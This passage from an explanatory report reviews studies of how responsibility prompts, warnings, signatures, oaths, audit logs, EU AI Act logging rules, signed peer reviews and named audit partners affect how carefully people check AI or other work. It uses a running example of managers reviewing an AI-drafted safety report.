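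They probably averaged each physician's ten cases before taking the difference. Otherwise, a score of 0.040 would mean that physicians in the dynamic group were almost certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in the 28% they got wrong. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), also describes a comparison across all the cases.

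On this reading, a physician who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and gets seven of ten right has a perfect score of zero, even if she can't tell which three are wrong. So the dynamic group had a realistic view of their overall performance, but they may not have known which diagnoses to doubt. The physicians who shared responsibility equally were probably overconfident, since their confidence averaged nearly 90% but only half their answers were right.

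### What the prompts may have done

Liu and Wu suggest that reminding physicians of their responsibility at the moment of disagreement made them verify more carefully. But according to the protocol they filed with ISRCTN, physicians in the dynamic group also saw how confident the AI was, and the prompt included an instruction to verify the information actively. Either could have helped without making the physicians feel more responsible.

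A secondary result makes the AI's confidence level a plausible explanation for the dynamic group's better diagnoses. Physicians in the dynamic and equal-responsibility groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did. The two groups did this to a similar extent, but the dynamic group made far more correct diagnoses. Its physicians must have been better at choosing when to defer to the AI, and knowing how confident it was could have helped. A clearer experiment would show every group the AI's confidence level and ask some physicians to verify without mentioning responsibility.

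The poor result under equal responsibility looks like loafing, and Liu and Wu mention social loafing and diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because others share the burden. They did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The platform recorded every physician's answers in all four groups, and each case had a reference diagnosis, so the groups did not differ in identifiability or in the standard for judging answers. The physicians who shared responsibility reported a lighter mental load, as loafers might, but so did the dynamic group, which got the most cases right.

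The session also took only about ten minutes, including a questionnaire, which left physicians less than a minute to read each case, make a diagnosis and consider the AI's reasoning. They had time to reconsider a diagnosis but hardly any to look something up.

Because the patients were fictional, physicians who accepted full responsibility faced no risk of a lawsuit. Liu and Wu conclude that liability pressure alone may be insufficient to overcome bias, but they tested only a sentence about responsibility, not the prospect of being sued. Physicians, like the professional pilots in the flight experiments, may also feel responsible without being told.

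### Mistakes that nobody reopened

When a physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's, the system went straight to the next case, so no prompt could correct a mistake they shared. Suppose a physician and an AI system each get three of ten cases wrong, and they give the same wrong diagnosis in two of them. They disagree on only two cases, one where the physician is wrong and one where the AI is. A physician who resolves both disagreements correctly still finishes with two mistakes.

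This limits how far the result applies to reviewing AI drafts. The physicians formed their own opinions before they saw the AI's, so the two could disagree. The three managers start from the AI's draft and have no figure of their own to compare with the one on page 30. The company could create useful disagreements by having a manager work out a few key figures from the test data before she opens the draft, then prompting her wherever her figures differ from the draft's.

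The effect of prompts may also wear off. Liu and Wu warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. A ten-minute session is too short to show how soon that would happen.

### Recruiters warned about errors or about the law

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) at the University of Graz compared a statement about responsibility with a warning that the system makes mistakes. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine that they were recruiters. For each of two jobs, a head of marketing and a branch manager of a psychosocial facility, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five.

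For each job, the researchers planted three errors in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be judged by automated processing alone. Their instructions added that they were obliged to verify the ratings, were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. (Nobody actually asked them.)

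| Average result | Basic description only | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People warned about errors opened significantly more of the detailed pages for the first job. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for people given only the basic description. The statement about responsibility made no significant difference to any measure of checking.

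The warning's effect was inconsistent, however. The researchers measured time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard, and most of these measures did not differ significantly. On average, the warned group spent less time than the basic group on the applicants' main profile pages for both jobs. The warned group also did not choose better applicants, though they rated their own decisions significantly higher than the basic group rated theirs. They may have taken their extra effort as a sign of better results.

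Every group's choices averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. Participants who looked at more of the profiles chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49, so checking was probably worthwhile. But conscientious or able people may both check more and choose better, whatever the instructions.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the responsibility statement. One is that people improve when they are responsible for how they decide but not when they are responsible for the result. This doesn't fit well, because participants were told they would be asked about their reasoning. The other is that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the statement added little. The students who received the statement did take it in, since they agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the ratings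 out of a sense of responsibility. But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in checking.

The difference between the instructions may be that only one told people something new about the machine. Skitka's flight students likewise followed the fewest wrong instructions after someone explained how people over-rely on automation. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating warnings regularly, and suggest planting errors and pointing them out to people who miss them.

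Warnings can also make people more suspicious of advice without making them better at judging it. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to answer logic questions and estimate quantities from images. The researchers tried keeping a disclaimer on the screen, highlighting the AI's least certain words, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally became no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. In some conditions, they grew more confident after following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

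### Signing at the top of the form

A company could also change when reviewers accept responsibility. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in rather than after, supposedly because signing makes them think about ethics before they have a chance to lie.

In one of their experiments, 101 people solved puzzles at a dollar per puzzle and reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Another experiment used data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

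The idea was cheap and easy to adopt, and governments in several countries tried to put it into practice. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. The team included all five researchers behind the 2012 paper. One experiment repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect even a very small effect. The team also noticed that the odometer readings of the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the new form.

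In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers mostly cover moderate distances, but in these data every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. Thousands of customers had supposedly written down their new odometer readings without rounding them. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to co-author Mazar (2023) in *Living #100*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, later found signs that somebody had also tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving participants' data from one group to another.

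There is therefore no good evidence that moving a signature to the top of a form makes people more honest. Signing may still help. Kristal and colleagues mainly compared two signature positions and explicitly make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing.

Honesty oaths give some idea of what a promise can do. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small reduction in cheating across several experiments, although in one of them the oath increased it. Changing the oath's timing or small parts of its wording made no difference, but larger changes in wording may matter more. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 21,506 people played a tax game, most after taking one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which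 oaths would work best, so a company that writes its own attestation should test it.

### Honest reports of careless work

These studies of signatures and oaths are all about truthful reporting. People who have solved 12 puzzles can easily count them, and a signature may discourage them from claiming 16. But a manager who has missed a wrong figure on page 30 of a safety report can sign in good faith that the report is correct.

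The wording of many attestations makes this easier. Participants in the 2012 puzzle experiment declared that they had carefully examined the form and that, as far as they knew, it contained no mistakes or omissions. A manager who reads less of a report knows less that could contradict the second claim. Only the first claim concerns her effort, and the experiments did not measure how carefully people examined the material.

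Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, measured lying and effort separately. They asked 1,366 online workers to flip a coin ten times and paid ten cents for every head reported. They first asked about half of the workers to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and almost all agreed. Ten flips will all land heads about once in a thousand attempts, but 17.8% of workers who weren't asked to swear reported ten heads, compared with 12.9% of those who were.

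Anyone who finished the task in under 30 seconds had almost certainly not flipped the coin ten times. About 42% of workers without the oath and about 40% of those with it finished that quickly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The oath made the most extreme lies less common but did not get noticeably more people to do the coin flips. However, workers who took it spent about 30 seconds longer on the whole survey, so it may have made them a little more thoughtful.

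The workers had sworn only to answer truthfully, and a promise about the work itself might have been more effective. If the managers had to declare "I compared the figures in chapter 3 with the test data", a manager who hadn't done so would have to lie, do the comparison or refuse to sign. A supervisor could also ask to see the comparison. This is a reasonable argument for specific wording, though none of these experiments tested it. A manager who made the comparison but overlooked the discrepancy could still sign truthfully.

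A declaration after the work may also reveal who did not do it. Jacquemet and colleagues asked the workers who had not taken the oath whether they would swear that their reported number was truthful, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. Those who had finished too quickly, or had reported many heads, were less likely to swear. A manager has much less freedom to be candid if his refusal holds up a report and he must explain the delay to his supervisor. The company would learn more if it let managers record, without penalty, which chapters they hadn't checked. It could then send those chapters to someone else.

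## Audit logs: radiologists with AI results on record, and the EU rule on naming verifiers

A company that doubts its managers' declarations can keep an audit log of what happened to the safety report. Once the software exists, the log costs little and records events automatically, but someone has to choose which details it includes. If it stores the AI system's conclusions beside the reviewer's, it exposes every disagreement between them. An experiment with radiologists suggests that exposing disagreements may make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

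### The same X-rays, with the AI's verdicts kept or deleted

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, the experimenter read out a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI program but actually chosen by a member of the research team. He made 78 verdicts correct and 12 wrong, calling eight healthy patients abnormal and four cancer patients normal. The verdicts were the same in all three sessions, although the experimenter said each one tested a different program.

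In one session, the experimenter said the program's maker deleted the verdicts, so they would not stay in a patient's file. In another, he said that the researchers would keep both the verdicts and the radiologists' answers, and that hospitals using the program would keep the verdicts on file. In the last session, he again said everything would be kept, and the program also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal.

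| Session | Cancers missed (AI wrongly said "normal") | Needless follow-up scans (AI wrongly said "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdicts deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdicts kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdicts kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI verdicts. Radiologists recommended more needless scans when they thought the verdicts would be kept than when they expected them to be deleted (P = .03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = .13). On the other 78 X-rays, the AI helped equally in both sessions, raising the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 77% to about 90%.

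Wrong advice seems to have done much more harm than the record did. But Bernstein and colleagues chose the 12 X-rays from those the radiologists had read more accurately in the first session. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, so the radiologists would have made more mistakes on a second reading even without AI. This selection exaggerates the harm from wrong advice but does not affect the comparison between kept and deleted verdicts. An earlier mammography study that they cite did not depend on such a selection. When a computer aid failed to flag a cancer, 21% of readers who used the aid said cancer was present, compared with 46% of readers without it.

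Before each session, the experimenter also told the radiologists that two researchers, one of them a senior radiologist, would compare their performance with their colleagues'. He showed them a sample evaluation sheet that listed the correct answers and marked mistakes in red. The radiologists therefore had reason to expect that they would be identifiable and judged against a standard, but they still followed wrong advice. Every session included this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it made them more careful.

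The evidence about the record itself is thin. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether the verdicts would be kept. Five people reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so the difference in needless scans is about two decisions. The difference in missed cancers is about one decision out of 20. Neither difference would be significant in a simple count, so the result for needless scans depends heavily on the statistical model. The session with the box always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement in that session.

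Bernstein and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in hospitals, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. That is plausible, but a radiologist in a hospital also has the patient's history and earlier images to compare with the AI's result.

### Why a record can favour agreement

The sample evaluation sheet showed the AI's answer beside the radiologist's when the verdicts were to be kept, but the AI's column said "not recorded" when they were to be deleted. Only the first version could show that a radiologist's mistake involved rejecting correct advice from the AI.

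| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed | Nothing to explain | A mistake shared with the AI |
| Reviewer disagreed | A mistake the AI had warned against | A good catch, if anyone finds out |

Bernstein and his team later tested how a jury might treat these mistakes. In the 2025 study, more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that in the brain case, slightly more than 56% of people sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

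A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to agree when the AI flags something. If she wrongly overrules it, a patient may die and the log will contain the warning she rejected. Wrongly agreeing leads to an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in court.

The radiologist has no such reason to agree when the AI calls an image normal. If she suspects cancer, ordering a scan is the safer choice for her whatever the log contains. So if radiologists fear liability, keeping a record of the AI's results should increase needless scans more than missed cancers. The significance tests in the X-ray experiment seem to fit this, but the two differences were almost the same size (5.5 and 6.3 percentage points), so the experiment gives the explanation little support.

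The penalty for disagreeing with an AI extends beyond radiology and American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The participants were American and German laypeople and German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale.

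All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard dose from the AI than to reject it. Among Americans, the average ratings were 5.45 and 4.74. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave unusual treatment, which could explain the lower rating. A fairer comparison is between two doctors who both gave a nonstandard dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it. Americans rated the doctor who followed the AI 5.16 and the one who went against it 4.74. German physicians also judged following the AI significantly more reasonable, while German laypeople made no significant distinction.

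A company could reduce this penalty by logging the AI system's known error rates alongside its result, so that a later reader doesn't treat the result as the right answer. When people in the 2025 study learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong, the share siding with the patient after both the radiologist and the AI missed the abnormality fell from half to a third.

The log could also show what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled an AI system and missed bleeding in the brain. The researchers had used the same case before, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result,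 74.7% of people sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without AI. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so people were responding to how the decision was made. They may have valued an independent opinion, or simply thought that two readings were more careful than one.

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some hospitals already keep permanent records of what AI systems find. Some radiologists who reject an AI finding now explain why in their reports, which slows them down. This gives a tired radiologist another reason to agree, since agreement requires no explanation. If managers had to explain their corrections to the safety report, the company could balance the burden by also asking them to explain a random sample of the figures they accepted.

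Radiologists' fear of contradicting an AI result that is on record may fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary at first of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows how radiologists felt, not how often they deferred to the software.

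### Does electronic monitoring improve work?

The log in the X-ray experiment recorded answers, but many employers also record activity, such as keystrokes, calls or time spent on a task. Psychologists call this electronic performance monitoring and have studied it since the 1980s. If simply recording people's work made them more careful, monitored employees should perform better on average.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that employers who monitor openly and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes from workers. Their 2023 version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress whatever form it takes.

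Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, reached a similar conclusion from 70 independent samples. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01), and this held for both the quality and the quantity of work. Its correlation with stress was small (0.11, or about 1% of the variation) but reliably above zero. Monitored workers also reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or breaking rules.

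The experiments by Harkins and Cymek compared people whose individual results someone could judge with people whose results nobody could judge, so these averages do not necessarily contradict them. Researchers have often studied monitoring in call centres, where employees usually already have a supervisor and individual tasks, so a new recording system may add little evaluation potential. Much monitoring also measures activity rather than accuracy, which gives people a reason to look busy.

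In the studies that Siegel and colleagues analysed, monitoring with feedback had no clear link to performance (the correlation was 0.05, with an uncertainty range that included zero). It was associated with more stress (a correlation of 0.27, compared with −0.02 for monitoring without feedback) and lower job satisfaction.

This is a warning for any company that plans to give reviewers accuracy scores, but it is not strong evidence that feedback itself causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues examined each feature of the studies separately and also found more stress in real workplaces than in laboratories, so the apparent effect of feedback could partly reflect where the studies took place. Few of the systems resembled a private count of errors caught and missed.

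Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand washing in hospitals from their analysis because hand washing is a single, well-defined behaviour, unlike most jobs. Monitoring might have looked more successful if they had included those studies. Some parts of reviewing a safety report, such as opening an annex, are equally well defined, and a log can record them directly, though it can't record whether a manager understood the annex.

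People can also avoid a log. Ye argues that workers may turn to private tools or keep quiet about how they work if a record of AI assistance could reduce the professional credit they get. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI but often hid it from colleagues because it might make them look lazy. If the company logged how much of each correction its managers had written with AI, some might use AI on their own phones, which would make the log less accurate.

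### The EU's rule on naming verifiers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these choices into law. Its strictest logging rules apply to remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A false match could lead the police to question or arrest the wrong person.

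Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

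Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data, such as a face image, that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short if a wrongly identified person takes a year to bring a case.

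The two-person rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a false match may do the most damage. The duty to log the verifiers' names refers to this double verification, so it is less clear that a log must name anyone where the law has waived the second check.

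The rule does not apply to radiology either. Software that reads X-rays usually counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, so it must keep logs. But the Act does not require those logs to identify the radiologist who checked the result.

Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for remote biometric identification and a year later for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An organisation can find its own deadline in the current consolidated text. The original text mostly exempts systems already in use before the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

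### What two names in a log can prove

If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, an investigator can use the log to find out which database the system searched, which image produced the match and which two officers confirmed it. The investigator can then question both officers, and neither can deny having taken part. The officers know this in advance, so they may take more care.

The required log entries do not include how long each officer looked, what they compared or whether the second could see the first's answer. The logged times cover the system's use, which may differ from the time spent verifying. The Act's preamble suggests that automatic recording of the separate verifications by the system could be enough, so two clicks might satisfy the record-keeping duty even if neither officer looked closely.

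The second check catches many more false matches if it is independent of the first. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second officer sees the first's confirmation and becomes three times as likely to agree with a false match, both will confirm 12%. The logs would look the same in either case. Real mistakes are also likely to be related, because the system selects people who resemble the person in the image, and a resemblance that fools one officer may well fool another.

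Double verification also makes it more likely that a true match will be rejected. If each of two officers wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 19% of true matches will be rejected by at least one officer. An organisation that tracked only delays and lost matches would be tempted to encourage quick agreement.

A more detailed log could give supervisors a rough standard even if nobody knows the right answers. If the system assigned matches at random and also recorded rejections, a supervisor could compare verifiers. Suppose most officers reject 5% of matches, but one has confirmed 100 in a row. An officer who rejects 5% would do that by chance only about six times in 1,000, so the streak would be a good reason to check that officer's work. However, this comparison would not catch an officer who rejects 5% at random.

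### Choosing what to record

The company with the safety report faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It would learn something different about the three managers from each addition to its log.

| What the log contains | What a supervisor can establish | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Name and time of approval | Who approved the report and when | Whether they read it |
| Pages opened and time on each | Whether someone skipped a page | Whether they noticed what was wrong |
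| The AI's draft and the final version | What the manager changed | Whether the changes were right, and what the manager missed |
| The manager's own figures, entered before seeing the draft | How often the AI changed the manager's mind | Whose figures were right |
| Each manager's answers and the correct ones | How many known errors the manager caught and missed | Errors that nobody has discovered |

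Review times are most useful in extreme cases, such as an insurance doctor who signs a decision within seconds. Correct answers are the most useful entry in the log, and the company could obtain some by planting errors.

Recording a manager's own figures first is a practical compromise, because it shows where checking is most worthwhile. Suppose she works out 100 figures from the test data, the AI's draft differs on 12, and she switches to the AI's figure on 11 of them. The log shows that she usually defers, but that would be sensible if the AI were usually right. The company can find out by having someone recheck those 12. If the AI was right on eight and she was originally right on the other four, she gave up at least three correct answers. The company would also need to recheck a random sample of the other 88, in case she and the AI had made the same mistakes.

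## Signed peer reviews and named audit partners

An investigator can look up the officers' names in an EU log, but the log does not make them public. Medical journals and the regulators of company audits have gone further and shown reviewers' names to outsiders. These reviewers were already identifiable to the journal editors who chose them or the accounting firms that assigned them. Publishing their names let more people identify them.

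The reviewers and auditors checked work prepared by people, not AI, so the studies can't show whether publishing a checker's name reduces automation bias. But like the three managers, reviewers and auditors search a long document for an unknown number of mistakes, and their names are already on file.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal's editor usually sends it to specialists, who comment on it and recommend whether to accept it. Traditionally, the authors do not learn who the reviewers are. Some editors thought this was unfair, and some expected reviewers to put in more effort if they had to sign their reviews.

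Early evidence seemed to support signing. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), editors sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers and asked them to sign, but did not require it. About 43% signed, and their comments were more constructive. But good reviewers may be more willing to sign, and any reviewer may be more willing to sign a review they are pleased with. Later trials avoided this problem by choosing at random who would sign.

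Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether signing helps reviewers find errors. They took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. On average, the 221 who returned a report commented on only two of the eight weaknesses, whether or not they had to sign. No one found more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997). A group who did not know they were in a study did about as well as the others.

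*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) used real submissions to the British Medical Journal (BMJ). Each of 125 papers went to two reviewers, and the researchers randomly chose one of them to be named to the authors. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer that was, scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as how well it dealt with the paper's methods and whether it backed up its criticisms. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

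In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) studied 471 reviewers whose names the manuscripts' authors would see in any case. The researchers told about half of the reviewers that their signed reviews might also appear on the journal's website.

The fourth trial, by Walsh and colleagues (2000), took place at the British Journal of Psychiatry. Among the randomised trials of signing in *The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of research on openness in science, only this one found a significant gain in quality. Of 322 reviewers, 245 agreed to let authors learn their names. The researchers randomly chose which of these reviewers' reviews would be signed, and two trainee editors scored the reviews without seeing who had written them.

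| Trial | Who would newly learn the name | Effect on quality | Extra time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses, 1998 | Anyone who read the signed report | 0.1 to 0.4 fewer of the 8 weaknesses found (not significant) | Not reported |
| BMJ, 1999 | The authors | 0.03 points higher out of 5 (not significant) | No significant difference |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | The authors | 0.21 points higher out of 5 (P = .02) | 24 minutes |
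| BMJ, 2010 | Any reader of the website | Difference of 0.04 points out of 5 (not significant) | 25 minutes |

The two BMJ trials were precise enough to rule out a gain of 0.4 points. The psychiatry journal's gain is about half that size, and its statistical significance is a little doubtful because the analysis treated each of the 358 reviews as if a different person had written it. Only 135 people wrote them, and some wrote more than ten.

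Reviewers took longer in two of the trials, so a wider audience may well have increased their effort. At the BMJ, the prospect of publication raised the average review time from 157 to 182 minutes without measurably improving the reviews. It is less clear how reviewers used the extra time; they may have checked more references or polished their sentences. Signed reviews at the psychiatry journal were slightly more courteous, averaging 4.51 for tone on a five-point scale, against 4.27 for unsigned ones.

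Editors' scores can't settle this, because they don't measure accuracy. As van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge, a review can score well and still contain mistaken criticisms. A thorough-looking review can also miss the paper's worst error. Only the trial with planted weaknesses counted what reviewers had missed, and in that trial signing did not help.

### People who refuse to sign

When van Rooyen and colleagues asked reviewers to let authors know their names, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. The difference barely reached statistical significance. In the website trial, 55% declined without knowing which group their paper was in. The study included every eligible paper, so we can't tell how many would have refused an ordinary request. Refusals seem to have become less of a problem once signing was routine. *Is open peer review the fairest system?*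 reports that only a handful of BMJ reviewers a year gave open review as their reason for declining.

People who refuse may be worse reviewers to begin with. The psychiatry journal kept using reviewers who declined to join its trial, and the trainee editors scored their reviews too. Participants' signed reviews scored 0.56 points higher than the refusers' reviews, but participants' unsigned reviews also scored 0.35 points higher, so well over half of the gap had nothing to do with signing.

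Comparisons between reviewers who choose to sign and those who don't are hard to trust, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If a company let its managers choose whether to put their names on safety reports, the signed reports might well contain fewer errors even if signing had no effect on anyone. *The academic impact of Open Science* mentions that signed reviews in one publisher's journals were 15% longer, but those reviewers chose whether to sign. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found review scores about 5% higher at a journal with open review than at one with anonymous review, but the two journals covered different subjects.

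### Authors as an audience

Authors are poorly placed to hold reviewers to account, because they will notice unfair criticism but have no reason to complain about errors a reviewer missed. In the 1999 trial, authors gave an average of 3.20 points to reviews recommending publication and 2.65 to those recommending rejection, although they did not yet know the journal's decision. Editors scored the two kinds of review almost equally.

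A reviewer who wants to keep on good terms with the author therefore has a reason to be lenient. At the psychiatry journal, reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones. Named reviewers were also slightly more favourable in both BMJ trials, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Leniency would fit Tetlock's finding that people shift their views towards those of the audience they must answer to.

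Identifying reviewers to each other may work better, because a co-reviewer has looked for the same errors and can see what her colleague missed. An earlier BMJ trial revealed some reviewers' names to their co-reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* lists the trial as covering 527 manuscripts. Review quality rose by a statistically significant amount, but again by too little to matter to an editor.

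If the company wants its managers to be careful, it might do better to show their names to the regulator than to the team that built the AI system, because the regulator would care about the wrong figure on page 30, while the team would mostly notice corrections it considered unnecessary.

### How Britain and the United States named audit partners

A listed company must have an outside accounting firm check its accounts. One partner at the firm, called the engagement partner, leads the team and takes responsibility for its opinion. Traditionally, the published report carried only the firm's name.

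In Britain, shareholders' concerns led ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, to propose disclosing the names of the partners who sign audit reports in its 2005 policy proposal, *Shareholder involvement*. The Companies Act has required engagement partners to sign their own names in reports on financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggested a similar signature in 2009. It argued that signing would make partners feel more accountable and let investors see who was responsible. Accounting firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that signing would expose them to lawsuits. They also expected audits to become more expensive, because nervous partners would order unnecessary checks.

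After six years of argument, the regulator adopted Rule 3211 as a compromise. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, the firm must file a separate form within 35 days naming the engagement partner. The regulator publishes the form on its website. American partners still sign the report in the firm's name, so they can be publicly identified without signing their own.

### Measuring the quality of an audit

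Researchers can't count the errors an audit missed, just as the company can't count those its managers missed. Companies sometimes correct old accounts, but the average correction comes more than two years after the period in which the error began. Most studies therefore use indirect signs of audit quality.

One common sign is the size of unusual accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands. Managers can use them to move profit from one year to another, and a strict auditor should limit this. But accruals can also be unusual because a company's business has changed, so they are much weaker evidence than a seeded error.

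Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of the British rule. Unusual accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold (meeting one can be a sign that a company has adjusted its figures). More audit reports contained reservations about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and other European countries generally supported the view that audits had improved.

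Li then worked on a study of the American rule, *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), that reached a different conclusion. It first compared companies with themselves a year earlier. Unusual accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts fell, but fees rose and auditors seemed to make more mistakes in judging companies' internal controls. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) also found higher quality and higher fees in the first year, along with faster audits.

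A change from the previous year may reflect a general trend rather than the effect of a rule. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtracted the change at companies that the rule should not have affected. If, for example, unusual accruals fell by 10% where partners were newly named and by 9% where the public could already find their names, the new rule could account for only about one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

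No comparison group was perfect, so the researchers used three.

| Comparison group | Advantage | Weakness | Change in fees attributed to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American companies that had already named the partner in published annual meeting materials | Same country and same months | The new form made these partners easier to find too | About 4% higher |
| American companies with audit reports from the seven months before the rule | Same country, and no partner named on the form yet | Partners knew the rule was coming | No significant change |
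| British companies | Partners had signed since 2009 | Different courts and regulators | No significant change |

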